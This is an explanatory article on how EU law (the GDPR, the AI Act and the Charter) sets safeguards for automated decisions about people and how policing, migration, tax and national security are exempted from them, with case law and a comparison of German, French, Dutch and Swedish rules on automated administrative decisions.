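# Sector exemptions from general AI safeguards in EU law

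## What do the EU's general rules on automated decisions require?

European Union (EU) law contains general safeguards for decisions that computers make, or help to make, about people. Most of them come from two regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the handling of personal data. The AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026, governs artificial intelligence systems. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, ranks above both. These safeguards apply to both companies and public authorities, but EU law also exempts some sectors from some of them, wholly or partly. The most important exemptions concern policing, migration, tax and national security.

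Suppose a woman applies to her local authority for housing support. An AI system compares her income, her household and her past claims with those of earlier applicants, rates her as ineligible and sends out a refusal. No official looks at the file. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, uses an application for a public benefit to show why AI needs rules at all: often nobody can find out why a system reached its result, so nobody can easily tell whether it treated the applicant unfairly. If no exemption applies, she has these protections:

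- The authority may not leave the decision to a machine unless a law authorises it to, and that law must contain safeguards for her.
- The authority must tell her that a machine decides, and explain its logic.
- Before it starts, the authority must assess the risks to her data and to her fundamental rights.
- The developer must have tested the system for risk and bias, and built it so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule or stop it.
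- Developer and authority must both register in an EU database.
- She can demand reasons for the refusal, complain to two different regulators and go to court.

The parts of this list that come from the AI Act will apply to her only from December 2027, after a 16-month delay described in the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Refusing someone a benefit plainly has legal effects. It is harder to say what counts as a decision and how much a human has to do to be meaningfully involved.

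The authorities take a broad view of what counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that a platform makes a "decision" when it picks what content to show a user, notably where the consequences can be serious. (The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and the DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.) The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar line in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had only supplied a score to a bank that then refused a loan. The Court held that the score was itself the automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. That reasoning makes it hard for a benefit office to escape Article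 22 by having an official sign whatever the system proposes. Regulators' guidance asks for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, though how much scrutiny that takes in a busy office remains a matter of judgement.

The Court also held in that case that Article 22 is a prohibition, so the woman in the example does not have to invoke it. This matters because few applicants would know to.

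GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the three exceptions to the prohibition. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefit office can hardly use the contract exception, since it grants support under statute. Consent also fits badly, because someone who needs the money cannot freely refuse, so the office is left with authorisation by law.

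Paragraph 3 of the article, set out in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but only where the automated decision is based on a contract or consent. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must lay down "suitable measures", which the article does not list. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* says these measures may include human intervention. So a citizen dealing with a public authority, who cannot go elsewhere, depends on her national legislature for the safeguards that a bank customer gets directly from the GDPR. Under paragraph 4, whether a decision is based on contract, consent or law, it may not rest on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, without safeguards and either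 explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

Articles 13 and 14 require the authority to inform the applicant without being asked, whether it collects data from her or gets them elsewhere, such as from a tax register. Article 15 lets her request the information later. In each case she is entitled to know that solely automated decision-making takes place, what consequences to expect, and meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have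 changed the result might be. If the firm claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

Article 35 applies earlier, before any decision is made. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment whenever its processing is likely to create a high risk. One example in the article is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated, so the duty still applies when a person makes the final decision. States may skip the individual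 assessment if they already made a general one when passing the law that authorises the processing.

The text of Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed a reform of the GDPR in November 2025, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that it would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament should settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The 2016 wording remains in force until the two agree.

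### The AI Act

The GDPR focuses on people and their data, while the AI Act focuses on AI systems. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation that also incorporates concern for individual rights. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those with uses listed in Annex III, such as systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

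The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now reads. Article 6(3) lets a developer conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document that conclusion and still register the system. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation by automated means. The housing system profiles people, so the exception does not apply to it.

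The Act then divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, a software company would be the provider and the local authority the deployer, but an authority that commissions a system and runs it under its own name is both. A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose.

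Most of the duties fall on providers. Article 9 requires them to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also consider risks found through monitoring after release, and take measures until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so it does not cover harm caused by a harsh benefit policy. Under Article 10, the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The system must automatically log its operation. Provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their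 control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Human oversight under the AI Act is the job of both the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must supply those people and give them the training and authority they need. The Act does not require them to read every file. An official who can halt a housing system and monitors its overall performance may satisfy the Act even if no human sees a particular application. Only the GDPR addresses whether a human must review an individual case.

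For most Annex III uses, including benefits, Article 43 also requires the provider to check its own compliance, with no outside body involved. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in the EU database and keeps the technical documentation for ten years.

Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it and report the risk if it presents one, and tell people that they are subject to it. Public authorities must also register their use, and may not use a system that its provider has not registered. Before first using a system, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how, how often and for how long the authority will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how human oversight will work, and what the authority will do if things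 go wrong, including how people can complain. Since July 2026, public authorities may refer to their data protection impact assessment for the parts that overlap. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, but do not need approval to use the system.

That regulator can demand documentation and make a provider correct or withdraw a system. The applicant can complain to the regulator. Article 86 also entitles her to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if an official made the final decision.

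### The Charter and the duty to give reasons

Both regulations rest on rights that ordinary legislation cannot simply set aside. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data. Anyone who processes them must do so fairly, for specified purposes and on a legitimate basis. People may see and correct data about themselves, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) treat the GDPR as putting such constitutional commitments into practice, and find in it a clear policy preference for keeping humans in the loop.

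Article 41 adds a right to good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's file and reasons for the decision. Its text binds only EU institutions, but the Court of Justice has held that it reflects a general principle that national authorities must respect when they implement EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court.

The duty to give reasons makes the remedy usable. The classic case, from 1987, did not involve a computer. French authorities refused to recognise the diploma of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football trainer, and justified this by citing a special committee's opinion that contained no reasons. The Court held that he had to be able to learn the reasons, since otherwise he could not judge whether to sue and no court could review the refusal properly. Telling an applicant only that "the system" found them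 ineligible has much the same defect. National administrative law usually imposes the same duty, even where EU law does not apply. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, applied it to software that calculated nitrogen pollution for permits. The court required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions in the program so that people could challenge decisions based on it.

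These rights can be limited, except for their core. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the test for limiting them, which courts apply in steps. The Court's 2014 judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland*, on a directive that required telecoms companies to store everyone's call and internet records, illustrates these steps.

1. **Law.** Legislation must provide for the limitation, in terms clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them.
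2. **Essence.** The limitation must leave the core of the right intact. The directive passed, because it did not cover the content of communications.
3. **Objective.** It must genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or the rights of others. Fighting serious crime qualified.
4. **Suitability.** It must be capable of achieving that aim. Stored records were a useful tool for investigators.
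5. **Necessity.** No less intrusive measure may do the job equally well, and for personal data the Court demands *strict* necessity. Here the directive failed. It covered people with no link to crime, set no objective limits on access and required no prior review by a court or independent body.
6. **Balance.** Even a necessary measure must not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit.

The Court struck down the whole directive at the fifth step. Most disputes about exemptions are also about that step, because few people deny that catching fraudsters or terrorists is a legitimate aim.

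### How the layers fit together

The Charter has the same legal value as the EU treaties, so the Court can review regulations, directives and national laws against it. A regulation applies directly, so the applicant can rely on the GDPR before her local court without a national implementing law. A directive, such as the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) on data protection in policing and criminal justice, requires states to achieve a result through their own laws. National law can add rules where EU law leaves room for them, most obviously under the second gateway of Article 22 of the GDPR, but EU law prevails where the two conflict.

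The GDPR and the AI Act are both EU regulations, so they have equal rank. The EDPB (2026) took this view of the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, and respondents welcomed it, according to the EDPB's consultation report. Article 2(7) of the AI Act also expressly leaves data protection law unaffected, with two exceptions. The first, Article 4a, lets organisations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided that no other data would do, nobody else gets access and the data are deleted afterwards. Before July 2026 only providers of high-risk systems could do this, but now deployers and the makers of other AI systems can too, under the same conditions. The second, Article 59, lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects inside a regulatory sandbox, a test environment under official supervision.

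In all other cases, both sets of duties apply. A system that meets every requirement of the AI Act still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and being on the high-risk list does not authorise its use. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), the Commission and the EDPB were still drafting joint guidelines on the overlap in June 2026 and might finish them by the end of the year.

The two regulations also have different triggers, so an authority can fall under one without the other. If the housing office has an official properly examine each case, Article 22 no longer applies, but the AI Act still does. If the office instead replaces its AI system with a fixed formula that its staff wrote, Article 22 still applies but the AI Act does not, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

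## In what ways can a sector be let out of a general rule?

EU lawmakers can exempt a sector from a general safeguard in several ways, some of which leave people with far less protection than others. Under some carve-outs the general law still applies to fill any gaps, while others remove it completely. The term *lex specialis* describes only one of these mechanisms, which has quite strict conditions.

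### Lex specialis

*Lex specialis* is short for the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, meaning a special law displaces a general one. Around the year 200, the Roman jurist Papinian wrote that the specific prevails over the general throughout the law, and the emperor Justinian's *Digest* preserved the remark. Courts apply the maxim when two valid rules would decide the same case differently.

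The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law, gives a more exact account of the maxim. Trade law, environmental law, human rights law and other fields had each developed their own rules and institutions, which sometimes clashed. In 2002 the Commission set up a study group on the problem, later chaired by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi. The Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) contains the group's conclusions. The full Commission only "took note" of them and commended them to the UN General Assembly, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006). The conclusions concern law between states and do not bind the EU courts, but they show what the maxim requires.

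A more specific rule can set aside a general one only if both are valid, cover the facts of the case, deal with the same subject matter and lead to incompatible decisions. If a court can read the two rules so that people can comply with both, it should do so before setting either aside. For instance, the Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces to log who consults their databases, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. These duties overlap without conflicting, so the police have to fulfil both.

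In EU law, the rank of the special rule also matters. A national statute cannot override an EU regulation just because it is more detailed, whereas in international law it makes little difference whether the special rule comes from a treaty or from custom.

Even where the maxim applies, the special rule may do no more than fill in the meaning of the general one. The study group cites a 1996 International Court of Justice opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The group concluded that the general law remains valid, guides the reading of the special law and covers whatever the special law leaves out. If a special regime fails altogether, for example because its institutions do not do their job, the general law applies again.

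The maxim's main weakness is that it provides no test for which rule is special. The study group found no accepted definition of general international law, and settled for defining "general" as the opposite of "special". The LED covers nearly every kind of data processing in one sector, while the AI Act covers one kind of technology in nearly every sector, so each is the special law in some respect when the police use facial recognition. It is also debatable whether a law on products and a law on data have the same subject matter. If the general law is newer, its supporters can invoke a rival maxim, under which the later law prevails. The group concluded that the choice must depend on context. Legislators can avoid the argument by stating how a new law relates to older ones, as the AI Act does in Article 2(7).

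The group also listed reasons for the general law to prevail. The special law might frustrate the general law's purpose, harm third parties who benefit from it, or upset its balance of rights and obligations. Someone who loses a data protection right because of a sector law could make all of these arguments. The group nevertheless thought that specialised rules often suit their context better and can produce fairer results, but that the unity of the law suffers when departures become general and frequent.

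### Derogation, restriction and exclusion

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people when they hold data about them. If the EU gave banks separate notification rules, those rules would be lex specialis and would override the GDPR wherever the two conflicted, while the GDPR would still cover the rest. A derogation would let an organisation skip the notice under stated conditions, for example if reaching everyone would take disproportionate effort. A restriction would be a law that limits the duty for a public interest, such as a criminal investigation. An exclusion from scope would mean that neither the duty nor the rest of the GDPR applied.

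How a person can challenge an exemption depends on its type. If an authority relies on a derogation, she can argue that the authority has not met the conditions. If it relies on a restriction, she can argue that the law behind the restriction is too vague or disproportionate. If it relies on an exclusion, she has to show that the activity falls outside the excluded area. If she fails, the general law does not protect her, and she has to rely on her national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights.

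### Eight forms of carve-out

The most direct way to exempt a sector is *exclusion from scope*. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exclusion can also be partial. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in products under certain sector laws, such as cars and aircraft, as the amended text from Osborne Clarke shows. Lawmakers are meant to write AI requirements into those sector laws instead. An equivalence clause, Article 2(13), now also allows the Commission to limit duties for other products whose own laws protect people at least as well.

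A *parallel regime* replaces the general law with another one. Article 2(2)(d) of the GDPR excludes police and criminal justice authorities when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) governs that processing instead. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the processing, so a police force's personnel files still come under the GDPR.

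Article 23 of the GDPR allows a *restriction*. EU or national legislation may limit the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including the right to information and the protection against solely automated decisions. It may also limit the duty to tell people about data breaches, and the GDPR's basic principles as far as they correspond to those rights. The limit must serve one of ten listed interests, such as national security, public security, the fight against crime, or important economic or financial interests like taxation and social security. It must also respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate, a test much like the Charter's.

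Article 23(2) then sets a checklist for the law that imposes the restriction. Where relevant, it must contain specific provisions on:

- the purposes of the processing, so that an authority cannot use the restriction for something else;
- the categories of personal data, such as income records or health data;
- the scope of the restriction, meaning which rights it limits and how far;
- safeguards against abuse and against unlawful access or transfer;
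- the controllers, meaning the organisations that may rely on it;
- how long they may store the data, and the safeguards that apply in that time;
- the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- people's right to learn about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

The checklist makes a legislature spell out the restriction, though the words "where relevant" leave some room to skip items. It also prevents an authority from exempting itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a Latvian tax office, which had asked a classified advertising website for data about people selling cars, could not depart from the GDPR's basic principles unless legislation under Article 23 gave it that power. A restriction under Article 23 cannot cancel the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment or a person's right to complain to the data protection authority.

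With *authorisation by law*, the general rule forbids something until a legislature permits it. Under Article 5(5) of the AI Act, each member state decides whether its police may use live facial recognition in public, within the Act's limits. If a state passes no law, the ban remains in force. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR takes the same approach to fully automated decisions. In both cases, people's protection depends on the country they are in.

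A use can also fall outside the rules through *classification*, when it does not fit the category that carries the duties. Annex III of the AI Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but leaves out systems that only verify a person's claimed identity. Similarly, under Recital 42 in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), the ban on predicting crime from personal profiles alone does not cover tools that flag suspicious company transactions or help customs officers guess where smugglers have hidden drugs. These exclusions are reasonable, since the tools do not profile individuals. The weakness of this form is that a system's category depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

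Article 46 of the AI Act is a *procedural derogation*. Normally a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow the use of a specific system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, and other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

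In urgent cases the police or civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results. In principle, Article 46 changes only the timing of the check and leaves the requirements in place. In an emergency, however, the system may have affected people before anyone outside the police has looked at it.

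*Delay* can also work as a carve-out. Article 111 contains legacy clauses for particular users. AI components already in use before August 2027 in the EU's large databases for borders and policing, such as the Schengen Information System, have until the end of 2030 to comply. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers every use listed in Annex III, so it does not favour one sector.

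Finally, a law can keep the safeguards but *change the supervisor*. Under Article 3(48) of the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, replaces the national regulators when an EU body uses AI. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, Article 74(8) requires states to choose as supervisor either their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The change can strengthen protection if the new supervisor is more independent than the ordinary one, or weaken it if the new supervisor lacks staff or technical knowledge.

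### When the special rule is the stricter one

In the examples so far, letting a sector out of a general rule usually lowers protection or risks lowering it. But Recital 38 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's articles, uses the term lex specialis for a rule meant to raise protection.

The general rule is Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data, including the biometric data that facial recognition uses. The police may process such data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has clearly made public. Under Article 10 alone, a parliament could try to authorise live facial recognition to catch burglars.

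Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition and other real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions: to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority. Recital 38 describes these rules as exhaustive and as lex specialis (a specific rule that overrides a general one) to Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, so the police cannot rely on the grounds in Article 10 to do what the Act forbids.

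There are older examples of stricter special rules. In 2002 the Court of Justice decided the case of Rudolf Gabriel, an Austrian consumer whom a German mail-order company had promised a prize if he placed an order. The Court treated the rules on consumer contracts as lex specialis to the ordinary rules on where to sue over a contract, so Gabriel could sue in Austria.

In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), Giannini and Tas doubt that recital 38 will work as intended. They point out that countries such as Italy and the Netherlands simply copied Article 10 into national law. According to the European Data Protection Board, a copied article is too imprecise to serve as a legal basis for processing biometric data. Giannini and Tas fear that the police could now get around this obstacle by relying on the AI Act's exceptions.

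That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the recital, which denies that the Act is itself a legal basis for processing data. The police also need a national law under Article 5(5), as Giannini and Tas acknowledge. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the rest of the LED continues to apply, though the guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). There is still a smaller risk that a parliament might pass a vague law that matches the AI Act's list of aims and treat Article 10 as no longer relevant.

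The recital is also in tension with Article 2(7), under which the AI Act does not affect the LED, and a recital cannot override an article. The two are compatible if the AI Act only adds limits. Article 10 permits certain uses but never requires them, so a police force does not breach it by refraining from a use that the Act bans. There may be no conflict between the rules in the strict sense, and the main effect of the label is to stop the police from treating Article 10 as a way around the ban.

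The stricter rule covers only live identification, so Article 10 still governs searches of recorded footage. According to the Council's text, the rule also does not bind Denmark and binds Ireland only in part, because both countries have opt-outs from EU policing law.

### Exceptions are read narrowly

When the wording of a carve-out is unclear, the EU courts interpret exceptions to data protection rules strictly. The safeguard applies unless an authority shows that its case fits the exception. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds exceptions to general rules throughout the Act and suggests representing them in a logic where a conclusion holds until new information overturns it. This logic also fairly describes how the courts treat exceptions.

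In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that two exclusions from the GDPR must be read strictly. One covers activities outside the scope of EU law, and the other covers police work under the Law Enforcement Directive. The case arose because Latvia allowed anyone to find out how many penalty points a driver had received, and one driver objected. The Court held that neither exclusion applied, because road safety was not national security and the road safety directorate was not a police authority for this purpose. The GDPR therefore applied, and the disclosure breached it.

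The Court has also held that an exception may not become the norm. An EU directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications but allows states to limit it for aims such as fighting crime. Sweden and the United Kingdom relied on this exception to make telecoms companies store records of all their customers' communications. In its *Tele2* judgment of 2016, the Court ruled that the exception could not justify blanket storage, because confidentiality would then apply only in rare cases.

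These principles matter most where the text is ambiguous. They cannot remove an exception that the legislature has written clearly, although the Court can strike one down if it breaches the Charter. It is less certain how they apply when lawmakers write a carve-out into a definition. For example, a border crossing point does not count as a "publicly accessible space" under the AI Act, so the ban on live facial recognition does not apply there. The Court might read that definition strictly, as it did the GDPR's exclusions, or treat it as simply setting the rule's scope.

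### One tool, five users

Suppose the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply and five organisations buy the same face-matching tool. A camera films an entrance, and software compares each face with a stored list and alerts staff to a match.

| User | Main EU laws that apply | Form of carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | GDPR, AI Act | None |
| Tax office | GDPR, AI Act | Authorisation by law, possibly with a restriction |
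| Police force | LED, AI Act | Parallel regime and authorisation by law |
| Border agency | GDPR or LED, AI Act | Classification |
| Intelligence service | Neither data protection law nor the AI Act | Exclusion from scope |

A shop that wants to use live facial recognition to spot known thieves has no sector exemption to rely on, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a narrow exception applies. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about 2.5 million euros over a similar system. The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition does not cover the shop, because it is protecting its own goods and not acting for the police. The Commission's guidelines make the same point about banks that look for fraud on their own behalf. The ban would apply if the police instructed and supervised the shop. The guidelines also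 list police use of live recognition to identify a shoplifter as an example of a prohibited use.

The tax office wants to know when people with unpaid tax debts visit its counter. The Court of Justice has held that the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) does not cover tax authorities when they collect data for ordinary tax purposes, so the office has to comply with the GDPR. To use biometric data, it would probably need a law that serves a substantial public interest, is proportionate and contains safeguards. Another law, under Article 23 of the GDPR, could limit what the office has to tell visitors. The biometric tool remains a high-risk system under the AI Act. If the office were investigating tax crimes with criminal law powers, the LED could apply instead of the GDPR.

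The rules for the police force depend on when the matching takes place. If it is live, the AI Act's special rule applies and the police need both a national law and approval for each use. If they search the recording a week later, the ban on live use does not apply, but the LED and the high-risk rules do. Under Recital 33, an officer carrying out an ordinary identity check may use an information system to identify someone who is present and refuses or is unable to give a name, without the prior authorisation that the AI Act requires for live use.

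At the border, the AI Act's rules on facial recognition depend on what the system does and where it is used. An e-gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photo performs verification, so it is neither banned nor high-risk as biometric identification. A camera that matches everyone in the passport queue against a watchlist performs identification and is high-risk, but the ban does not cover it because the Act does not treat the border control area as publicly accessible. In the airport's main hall, or on the street leading to a border post, the ban applies if the purpose is law enforcement. The Act also applies to Frontex, the EU's border agency, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as regulator.

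An intelligence service falls outside the AI Act if it uses an AI tool exclusively for national security. According to the guidelines, so does a private company that runs the tool for the service, because the exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user. If the tool later helps the police look for a robber, even temporarily, that use comes under the Act. Whoever uses it this way must first check that the tool complies.

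## When may national law allow fully automated administrative decisions?

Under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, a benefit office that wants a computer to decide applications on its own needs an EU or national law that allows this and contains "suitable measures" to protect applicants. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. Police forces instead come under Article 11 of the LED, which also leaves authorisation to legislation. The legislature that authorises the automation also chooses the safeguards, because Article 22(2)(b) leaves most other points open, such as which decisions a machine may take, who reviews complaints and how much applicants may learn about the system.

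Governments have legitimate reasons to automate. Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, argues that lawyers focus too much on how AI might harm the rule of law. The rule of law also requires officials to decide promptly and consistently and to apply the rules as written, and AI can help them do so. Daly distinguishes "thin" accounts of the rule of law, which mainly require clear rules and access to a court, from "thick" accounts, which also require tightly defined powers with built-in safeguards. A country's rules on automated decisions are a fair indication of which account its legislature prefers.

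### Four national models

In 2019 the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared the laws that member states had passed to implement the GDPR. Nine of them, including the United Kingdom, which was then a member, had specific exceptions and safeguards for automated decisions. Most of the nine offered only the three rights already listed in Article 22(3): human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. France and Hungary added a right to an explanation. Ireland and the United Kingdom regulated how an organisation must respond to a challenge, and Slovenia required an impact assessment. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the Court of Justice's rulings on Article 22, but national laws still differ widely, for example in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden.

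In **Germany**, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has since 2017 allowed an authority to fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes, such as closing a restaurant or merely imposing conditions on it. It has a margin of assessment when the law uses an open term, such as a candidate's suitability for public office, and the courts largely accept the authority's view. Full automation is therefore allowed only where the facts determine the result, as when someone registers a car online. Under section 24, the authority must also consider relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the program would miss.

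Other parts of the same Act are less protective. Sections 28 and 39 allow an authority that uses automated equipment to skip the prior hearing, and to omit reasons where the individual case does not require them. The general German safeguard also has exceptions for social and tax administration, two of the fields where automation is most attractive. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation in social administration unless there is cause for an official to handle the case. It does not mention discretion, although a case that requires discretion would usually give such cause. Tax offices have a similar rule.

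**France** moved from a ban to a detailed permission. A statute of 1978 barred any administrative decision that judged a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to automate individual decisions completely, under these conditions:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and is void without that notice.
- On request, the authority must disclose the data it used, their sources, and the system's parameters and weights as applied to the person's case.
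- The system may not process sensitive data, such as health data.
- If the person lodges an administrative appeal, a machine may not decide it alone.
- The authority must control the system and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated that person.

Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, the body that reviews French statutes. They argued that a self-learning algorithm would in effect write its own rules, a power that the constitution gives to the government. The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, on the understanding that an algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The Council also noted that if a protected interest, such as national defence,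 prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, a person must take the decision.

The ruling still allows an office to train a machine learning model on past cases, freeze it, test it and approve it, then do the same for each new version. The duty to explain in detail is probably the greater obstacle, since few offices could explain a large neural network that way. Parliament has also made an exception to the French disclosure rules for universities that use algorithms to sort applications. The Council accepted the exception in 2020 because it protected the confidentiality of the selection panels' deliberations, but required each university to publish its criteria afterwards.

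**The Netherlands** has a general authorisation in Article 40 of its GDPR implementation act, which lifts the prohibition wherever an automated decision is necessary for a legal obligation or a public task and does not rest on profiling. It covers a program that calculates an allowance from a child's age, but not one that rates the parents' reliability. Under the article, private organisations can satisfy the requirement of suitable measures by granting the three rights in Article 22(3) GDPR. For administrative authorities, it names no particular measure and leaves the matter to general administrative law, which requires them to give reasons and to reconsider the whole decision if an affected person objects. Human review therefore comes only after the decision, and only for people who object in time.

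**Sweden** has the most permissive text of the four. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automation among the ways an authority may reach a decision. It does not exclude discretionary decisions or profiling. In 2022 the legislature gave municipal boards a similar power, which matters because municipalities handle social assistance. Applicants rely on the Act's ordinary rules, which usually require authorities to give reasons, correct certain errors and accept appeals.

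The woman whose housing application an AI system rejected would be in a different legal position in each country. Rating her against earlier applicants is profiling, so a Dutch office could not rely on Article 40 and would need a more specific law. A French office could use the system only if it could explain the result to her in detail. German social law would allow an automated refusal unless something in her case called for an official to handle it. Swedish law would allow an automated refusal, which she could appeal.

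### The minimum that the Court set in *SCHUFA*

The Court of Justice has since narrowed these differences, at least on paper. Its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) concerned a rejected loan applicant who had asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the bank alone had made the decision.

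The Court saw that, under this argument, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give because it did not know how SCHUFA produced the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would owe nothing. The Court avoided this result by asking whether the lender drew strongly on the score.

The same test applies to public offices that keep an official in the process. Soon after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered software that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers were supposed to make the final assessment, but the court held that this was not conclusive and that the lower court had to establish how far the estimate determined what the advisers did. *SCHUFA* sets no numerical threshold for strong reliance. The best evidence would probably be how often officials depart from the system's output and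 whether they have the time and information to do so.

Drawing on recital 71, the Court also held that "suitable measures" require the authorising law to oblige the organisation to use appropriate mathematical or statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low, correct errors, secure the data and prevent discrimination. The law must also grant at least the three rights in Article 22(3), so human intervention is no longer optional.

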